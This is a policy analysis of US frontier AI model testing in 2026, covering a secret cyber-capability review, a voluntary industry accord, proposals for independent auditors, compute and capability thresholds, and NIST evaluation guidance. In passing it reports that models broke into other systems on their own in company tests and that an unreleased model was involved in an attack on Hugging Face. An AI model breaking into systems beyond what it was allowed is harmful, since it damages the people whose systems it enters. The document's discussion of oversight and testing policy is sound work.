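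The same people described how a review would work. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log in detail who had access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer has less time to fix a serious problem.

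Under one reported rule, "employees" would have limited access to the model during the review. The rule is hard to interpret, but Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That reading would make the rule important, because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A limit on internal use would address that danger, but only during the review and only if the developer had submitted the model.

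The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that an advanced model causes before its release. Axios's sources pointed out this gap in September, after one such incident, the Hugging Face attack, had already happened. They also said that companies still did not know how to start a review, who would conduct it or how to tell whether a model was covered. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

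These accounts may be incomplete, and the sources may have interests of their own, but they agree on the main points. Semafor also reported before the 4 August meeting that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it did, companies with testing agreements may have noticed little change, and the framework's main effect would have been to bring the NSA and other security agencies into a process the Commerce Department had been running.

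### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump published the two-page text on his platform, Truth Social. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, was not among the six.

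The accord describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- **Internal controls:** the company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The risks to watch include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into systems.
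- **Internal checks:** a team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **External audit:** an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- **Board oversight:** an independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the other three groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

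The accord is broader than Order 14409 in some respects. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, and it applies during training, when the government may not yet have seen the model. It also deals directly with models that break into other systems on their own, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported seeing in tests. But the auditors report to the company's board, so a bad finding might never reach the government or the public. The directors who receive it also have a duty to investors who may want the model released.

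The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises. Without such checks, the accord works mainly as a public standard that journalists, investors and employees can hold the companies to.

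Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days after the signing, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

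Trump said the Force would meet AI companies, consumers, public-interest and faith groups, and operators of critical infrastructure. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). In November the White House said he had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. The statement, as ABC News reported it, did not mention any power over developers.

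Clayton has said that the Force will review existing law and consider what Congress might do. He expects AI oversight to develop through discussion, and compared it to the way financial firms worked out their risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him, because AI companies have no equivalent regulator. Those two agencies can write binding rules and punish firms that break them, so a bank that discusses its risk models with them knows they may use those powers if the discussion fails.

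### Speed, secrecy and consent

Clayton argued for speed in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because a country that falls behind is more exposed to its adversaries. People who hold this view see a long review as itself a security risk, because American hospitals and banks would wait for the best defensive tools while Chinese developers kept working. The 30-day limit caps that wait, and a developer can use the time to prepare its release.

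But this argument only supports keeping the review short. A compulsory 30-day test would delay a model no longer than a voluntary one. A short review can also weaken the testing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review period might be too short to identify some risks, and if testers find a serious one in the last week, the developer has to choose between launching on time and fixing it properly. Some of the most alarming failures of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models, so an earlier release would not have helped anyone defend against them.

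There are good reasons to classify the tests and keep companies' data confidential, though secrecy is harder to justify for other parts of the system. If the NSA published its benchmark, attackers would learn which abilities it worries about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies are also unlikely to hand over their most valuable product unless the government promises to protect it.

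These reasons for withholding the procedures are weak. The White House could say whom a developer should contact, which offices will review the model and how long they will keep it without revealing any test question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Some tech companies don't know either, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not opt in because they knew too little about the process, which would defeat the purpose of a voluntary system. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers also worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

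Secrecy doesn't guarantee security, either. Companies worried that attackers would target the federal systems holding Biden's reports, and the Congressional Research Service raised the same worry. Strict access logs would help investigators after a theft but might not prevent one.

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to the limits of presidential power. Congress has not authorized a licensing system for AI models, so an order that created one would face an immediate court challenge. Officials can negotiate an agreement in weeks and revise it when the technology changes. Cooperation has also produced access to models, including some without their safeguards. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

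The main weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it, and those that expect bad results have the most reason to. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." This objection also applies to compulsory review, which Chinese developers could ignore unless the government was prepared to restrict the use of their models in the United States.

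The problem is more serious with American companies, over which Congress could give the government real authority. They have cooperated so far, but while they want the government's help with data centers and after seeing it force Anthropic to take models offline. This is poor evidence of what they would do under a friendlier administration if a test threatened an important release. The accord's signatories accepted that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense.

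## The cases for independent public testing and for no review before release

Biden's order left developers to test their own models and report the results, while Trump's lets security agencies test them in private. Some critics think both arrangements rely on testers who have a stake in the outcome. They want testers who work for neither the developer nor the White House and use public criteria. Other critics oppose any government review before release because they think officials will use it to decide which companies may sell which models.

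### Independent testers and published criteria

AI developers still evaluate their own models or choose the vendor that does, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out. In contrast, car buyers don't rely on a manufacturer's own crash tests, and outside accountants audit public companies' books.

The White House accord of September 2026 did little to change this. Its six signatories promised outside assessments of their safety controls, and on 3 December the White House published deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies can therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards have to exist, and the audits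 have no deadline for completion.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) noted in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably profit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, tell it to leave biological weapons out of the assessment, and still keep its promise.

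Government testers have interests of their own. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the lack of public criteria for trusted partners lets officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to the newest models before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026), staff at the government's testing center were reporting informally to a White House office.

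The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2026, proposes two changes that would leave most of Order 14409 intact. Its main complaint is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

The Department of War would bring in federally funded research and development centers as assessors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), contractors run these centers, which depend on federal money and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't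 depend on fees from the developers they would assess.

Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, where an outside assessor first examines the service. But the cloud company normally pays that assessor, a conflict of interest that the research centers would avoid. If the NSA director rejected a center's findings, a second expert opinion would at least be on file.

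The other change would have NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital network could then check whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria if it objected.

This plan gives testers more independence from developers than from the administration. The NSA's parent department would also sponsor the assessors. That department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". A center funded by the department may find it awkward to clear an Anthropic model that the department dislikes.

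A civilian sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research center at the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry, but the center would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

The September proposal relies on private auditors instead. It would create a federal clearinghouse, unrelated to the one for software flaws in Order 14409, that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers who opt in, and collect fees from those developers. Assignment would give auditors less reason to please developers, who might otherwise avoid auditors known for harsh reports. The Federation of American Scientists argues that such a body is more necessary now because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

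But the clearinghouse would share the main weakness of Order 14409. A voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", in the words of an article about the order in the online journal Just Security. Membership would probably have to be a condition of something developers want, such as federal contracts.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor also adds cost and delay, but considers both manageable because the research centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those staff may not be available, however. If it took five days to set up a model at a center and another five to write and review the findings, only 20 of the order's 30 days would be left for testing. Assessors could save some of that time by starting while the model was still in training.

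Good evaluators are scarce, and many have ties to the companies they would examine. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, said that Christiano joined the board after it ended and that METR takes no money from frontier developers. A clearinghouse could remove financial conflicts more easily than personal ones. Because the field is so small, personal conflicts will mostly have to be handled through disclosure.

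Published criteria could cover which harms testers look for, how much evidence they need and what happens after a bad result, while the test questions and any working attack code stayed secret. The research centers suit this arrangement because they already do classified work. Private auditors would need security clearances or would be limited to unclassified tests. Either way, the public would have to trust the assessors about the secret material.

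Even an honest, independent auditor can misjudge a model's hacking ability if the test is poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but it also warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

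### How a voluntary review can become a license

Opponents of pre-release review think a company that needs the government's goodwill can't safely refuse its requests. Their main evidence is two interventions in June 2026. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any compulsory license, and OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

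OpenAI confirmed the limited launch on 26 June and said it did not want such reviews to be the norm in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concluded that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one."

An informal license can be worse than a formal one, because a licensing law would normally tell a company what it must prove, how long officials have to answer and where it can appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration.

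*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders still did not know about the completed framework: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

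Free-market institutes also worry about what officials might ask for in return for approval. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration can extract concessions from a company that cannot earn revenue until the government approves its product. Officials might start with reasonable safety requests and end with demands about what a chatbot may say. The Cato Institute (2026) expects a pre-approval system to punish companies that are out of political favor, and thinks the risk is particularly high for products that can create expressive content. Politico noted that if models count partly as speech, requiring approval before release could be a "prior restraint", which the First Amendment forbids.

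Review may also favor large firms. The leading developers have lawyers, security staff and contacts in Washington, and they have seen the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source companies were mostly not invited to the discussions. ICLE, a law and economics institute, praised the order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* for not requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model. But it warned that classified benchmarks and federal decisions could still create a gatekeeping system that favors incumbents and slows innovation.

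Delay matters more to a company with one product than to Google. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, described the 90-day period in an earlier draft of the order as longer than a product cycle.

Developers of open models have an additional problem because publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone at once, whereas a closed developer can first let a few trusted partners use a model over the internet and widen access later. The framework reportedly excludes open models, which might help their developers catch up because they would face fewer obstacles. According to Nolan, however, even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

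Supporters of open models think the government should punish specific misconduct instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Washington's recent complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, which are problems whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Restrictions could also help China. Many universities, startups and governments can't afford to build a frontier model, and according to another Just Security article, they would build on Chinese open models if American ones disappeared.

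The timing of the June interventions weakens the case against testing itself. Officials did not finish the framework until August, so neither intervention took place under it, and officials could repeat both even if Trump revoked Order 14409. The interventions are good evidence that the executive branch has too much discretion, but weaker evidence that a review with published rules and deadlines, which might have protected Anthropic, would make things worse.

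The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion. It would keep review, but it wants Congress to set clear requirements and perhaps let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review.

Some lawyers think the fear of licensing is exaggerated. A third Just Security article argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. That is less reassuring when the government makes requests privately, because a company that quietly complies never brings a case. Lawfare wrote that a draft order Trump had dropped was about as mild as a serious government response could be.

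Lawfare also published a reply to the argument about China. It accepts that heavy rules can entrench large firms but disputes the claim that Chinese developers are racing ahead without regulation.

Opponents of review have more trouble explaining what should happen when a company builds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Punishing hackers afterward doesn't give a hospital time to repair its software. A White House official told Curi that worried companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models", but a company under pressure from competitors may not do so. Open weights make the problem harder, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

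Helen Toner of Georgetown University raised a different objection in Politico. She argued that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which only insiders can use them. Her argument is strong against tests that happen only just before release, but it doesn't count against outside testing during development, which supporters of independent assessment could add to their proposals.

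### The shared demand to publish the framework

On 9 September 2026, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help the companies capture their regulators.

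Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy went to court after its information request. The government then released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

Supporters of independent testing and opponents of review both want the White House to publish the framework, but for different reasons. Supporters of testing need to know the criteria to judge whether the tests are any good. Opponents of review want written limits on what officials can demand, and many would still want the review to end after publication. If the White House published the framework, the coalition would probably split over whether to strengthen it.

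The four views on testing lead to different answers to these questions:

1. Which models should the government test, and should it choose them by computing power or by measured ability? Opponents of review would choose none.
2. How closely should official guidance direct testers, and how much of it should be public?
3. Who should act on a bad result: the developer, a security agency, an independent body or nobody in government?
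4. Should the rules require particular techniques for protecting personal data, or leave the choice to developers and agencies?
5. How much access do testers need, and can they have it without exposing a model's weights or dangerous details of what it can do?
6. What should happen to a developer that refuses a test or releases a model despite a bad result?
7. Should agencies demand test results for the AI they buy, given that a company can decline the sale but may badly want it?
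8. Should the United States copy governments that have made testing a legal duty, or would that slow its developers too much?

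## Which models are tested, by computing power or measured capability

Companies and researchers have released thousands of AI models, but very few of them could help anyone do serious harm, so a testing rule needs a way to identify those few. Biden's order selected models by the computing power used to train them, while Trump's selects them by their measured ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### The thresholds in Biden's order

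Section 4.2(b) of the White House order set the main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gave no reason for the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and one that helped to design a virus could be dangerous even at that size. The order didn't define "primarily", but a model whose training data was 40% genetic sequences probably fell under the higher threshold.

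A computing cluster counted if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines were in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. All these figures were to apply until Commerce set technical conditions.

A developer can check a planned model against the main threshold with one multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for every parameter, or weight, and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. About two of the six go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

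6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The research institute Epoch AI gives the same figure. It is 38% of Biden's threshold, so the order's interim rule did not cover the model. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 chips if each is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so they perform fewer useful operations than their rating. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. It would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. A company with half as many chips could train the same model in about 58 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

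Computing clusters have grown a lot since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days.

### Why regulators count operations

Computing power is only a proxy for danger, but officials can measure it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favors computing-power thresholds, argues that they are objective and let a government step in before a dangerous ability appears. A capability test requires an existing model, whereas a company planning a training run already knows roughly how many operations it will take. Large runs are also hard to hide because the chips they use are physical objects that come from a few suppliers.

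A developer can use the same arithmetic to stay under the threshold. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer cuts the data to 33 trillion tokens, the total drops to 9.9 × 10²⁵ and the model falls outside the rule, although it will probably be almost as capable.

Officials would also need the company's own records, because outsiders can't measure a training run precisely. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates the computing power from benchmark scores. On models where it knew the true figure, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI thought Anthropic had probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that includes Biden's threshold.

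### What computing power misses

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a higher figure by tracking which model reached each capability score with the least training.

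Suppose a capability took exactly 10²⁶ training operations to reach in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. If the computation required halved each year, it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026. If it fell tenfold a year, it would be 10²³. If it fell fiftyfold a year, it would be 8 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 could perform in about three weeks. The fiftyfold result is hard to believe and shows how uncertain the estimates are, but even the slowest rate would put the capability well below the threshold within three years.

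Small developers may not benefit from all of the measured progress. Epoch AI describes evidence that certain improvements save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. If so, models far below the threshold have gained less than the measured rate implies.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is a more direct way to stay under the computing-power threshold. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. A frontier model might not compress as well. Biden's order did not say whether the teacher's operations counted toward the student's total.

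Further training can also add a lot of ability with little computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by training operations would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

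A developer or user can also apply more computing power when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model that makes heavy use of repeated attempts and longer reasoning might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. The paper found that all existing computing thresholds count the computing power used in training but leave out what is used to run the model.

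*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining the computing power used to train a model with the computing power used to run it, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. If running the model had half the weight of training, a model trained with a tenth as much computing power as another would score the same if it had a hundred times as much to answer with. A developer knows how much computing power it used for training but can't know how much its customers will use on a hard problem. Regulators would have to assume an amount, and the right assumption would keep changing as the price of computing power fell.

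Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of five to ten times a year, and attributed about threefold of that to better algorithms and the rest to causes including cheaper chips and competition. Both works measure the price of using a model, so their figures can't be converted directly into numbers of training operations. But the falling price means that attackers with small budgets can afford many more attempts.

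### How many models now exceed 10²⁶

The first model in Epoch AI's records to pass Biden's main threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that 10 notable models would exceed the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by 2030. An exact count is impossible while developers keep their training figures private.

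The totals also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A rule that counted every variant would cover many more models, but one that counted only original training runs could miss a variant with a dangerous ability.

Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says the threshold must come down, because developers will need less and less computing power to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Each position is right for a different aim. A government should raise the threshold every year if it wants to watch only the few most advanced developers. If it wants to catch every model able to help build a biological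 weapon, it should lower the threshold, and would soon be dealing with hundreds of developers. Biden's order required Commerce to update the threshold but did not specify which aim it should serve.

### Measured cyber capability

Order 14409 avoids much of this by using the ability itself as the criterion, regardless of size, so even a small distilled model can qualify if it is excellent at breaking into networks. Overall ability poorly predicts a particular skill, even among the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch AI's general index, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but it scored below Fable on software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167.

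Measuring capability is much harder than counting operations, however, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt, testers who allow one attempt will nearly always see it fail. If they allow 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. So a model might fall below the threshold in a test with few attempts but easily exceed it when an attacker can make many more. Biden's thresholds ignored computing power at the time of use, but testers measuring capability have to decide how much of it to allow.

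Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or instructions. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could make an underestimate more likely by submitting an early version, since the order lets companies ask about models still under development. Further training might then make the model capable enough to be designated.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If the best models all complete a benchmark in full, it can't show which of them is more dangerous. The NSA will have to keep writing harder tasks and decide each time whether to change the threshold too.

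If the threshold stays fixed, ordinary models will soon reach it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by six to seven months on a public index of cyber capabilities. If a capability makes a closed model covered in January, an open model with the same capability may therefore be available to download by August. The White House framework reportedly excludes open models.

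### What a developer can know in advance

| Stage | Under a computing threshold | Under the secret cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The company can calculate whether the model will cross the line | It can only guess from the abilities of earlier models |
| Training | A running total shows when the model crosses | It can test partly trained versions and ask the government about them |
| Before release | It knows the total, but may be unsure whether distillation or later training counts | It can run public cyber tests, but has to wait for officials to say whether the model is covered |
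| Still unknown | Whether the model is dangerous | Where the threshold lies and whether it has moved |

The wait for the government's answer may matter more to a company than the answer itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for that answer, and that developers have little ability to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that secrecy gives officials some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling the public. A company that planned its launch around last spring's understanding of the threshold could find that understanding out of date.

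A secret threshold has an advantage over a public one such as 10²⁶ operations, because companies can't as easily build models that fall just below it. But a company that doesn't know the threshold may also fail to ask about a model that exceeds it, and nothing in a voluntary system corrects that mistake.

### Combining the two

Biden's order used both capability and computing power. Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, or could easily be modified to do, but the order used interim computing thresholds in place of that definition. While those thresholds applied, developers had to report a model if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how dangerous it was.

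The European Union also starts from computing power, with a lower threshold of 10²⁵, but the European Commission can revise the figure and add benchmarks without a full vote of the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Llama 3.1 405B is above that threshold.

A better combination would use computing power to decide which models take a quick test, and the result to decide which get a full security review. Suppose 100 models a year cross a fairly low computing threshold and five of them are dangerous. If a quick test flags four of those five and 10 of the harmless ones, security specialists have 14 models to examine closely instead of 100, but they miss one dangerous model. The quick test should therefore flag models on even slight evidence of danger, although this would cause more false alarms. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with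 more than 10²⁵ operations and could not rule out another 22. The number must be higher now, so the quick test would have to be cheap.

Some small models would still go untested. Officials could cover some of them by requiring tests for models distilled from covered ones, and for any model that does unusually well on public cyber tests, whatever its size. Neither step would help much with a developer who trains in private and publishes no scores. *The Closing Window* warns that counting computing power will probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

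The White House could adopt part of this design without a new law. It could publish a computing threshold above which it expects developers to ask whether a model is covered, and set a deadline for its answer. Smaller companies that never saw the framework would then at least know when to ask.

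## What the official guidance tells testers to do

Once officials have chosen a model to test, testers must decide what to try, how hard to try and how to report the results. Most official U.S. advice on this comes from NIST. The advice is voluntary, and nearly all of the documents on dangerous capabilities are still drafts.

### The general framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order. It applies to any AI system, from a résumé filter to a frontier model, and divides the work into four functions:

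- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the system's risks and who can stop its use.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test for those harms, and record the methods and conditions.
- **Manage:** use the results to decide whether to release, change or withdraw the system.

A benefits office applying NIST's framework to a new chatbot would name an official who can switch it off. It would list claimants who speak little English among the people a wrong answer could hurt, test the chatbot on the questions those claimants ask, and then decide whether to launch it. NIST also recommends involving people who didn't build the system. But the framework has no passing score, so the office could complete all four functions and still launch a chatbot that gets a fifth of its answers wrong.

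A companion document, AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST released the final version on 26 July 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The document covers 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, false statements made with confidence, and leaks of personal data. In it, NIST warns that tests before release may not match how people will use a system. For example, a high score on a professional licensing exam doesn't show that a model can do the job.

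AI 600-1 describes several kinds of red team: members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, and people working alongside an AI model. Members of the public are good at finding failures that ordinary users will encounter, but it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone cause harm. NIST says the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise, and advises organizations to analyze the results further before basing decisions on them. The document doesn't specify how many testers to use or how long they should spend, although both affect how much a lack of successful attacks shows about a model's safety.

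### The misuse-risk drafts

On 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's order for red-teaming guidelines, NIST released a first draft of AI 800-1, on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which it lists among its responses to the order. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. NIST (2025) took comments on it until 15 March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, updated March 2026) describes the project as still active in August 2025, but no final version seems to have followed, so developers never got finished red-teaming guidelines from the order.

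In the drafts, the developer starts before the model exists by writing threat profiles that identify who might misuse it, what harm they could do and how. The developer also estimates the new model's capabilities from those of earlier models and decides how much risk to accept. After training, it measures the model's dangerous capabilities, has a red team try to get around the safeguards, and compares the results with the risk limit it set. It keeps watching for misuse after release.

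The order of these steps matters because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes. The second draft also emphasizes marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to what people could already do with other tools. A model that repeats a procedure adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well.

### The benchmark guidance

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which a program scores. NIST released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organizations that use AI.

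Smith (2026) explained in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the evaluator first writes down what the test should measure and how people will use the result, then picks a benchmark and records whether it measures that ability directly or is a proxy for it. Next, the evaluator sets the test conditions, such as how long the model may reason, which tools it has and whether it can use the internet. After running the test and checking for bugs, the evaluator calculates the uncertainty and reports the result without generalizing beyond what the benchmark covered.

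NIST separates two sources of uncertainty. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, and a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating a test reduces only the first. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives the same answers on all five runs. The evaluator now has 500 answers, but the standard error for the wider population of questions is still √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. Treating the 500 answers as independent would wrongly give 1.8 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a finished NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, covers these calculations in more detail.

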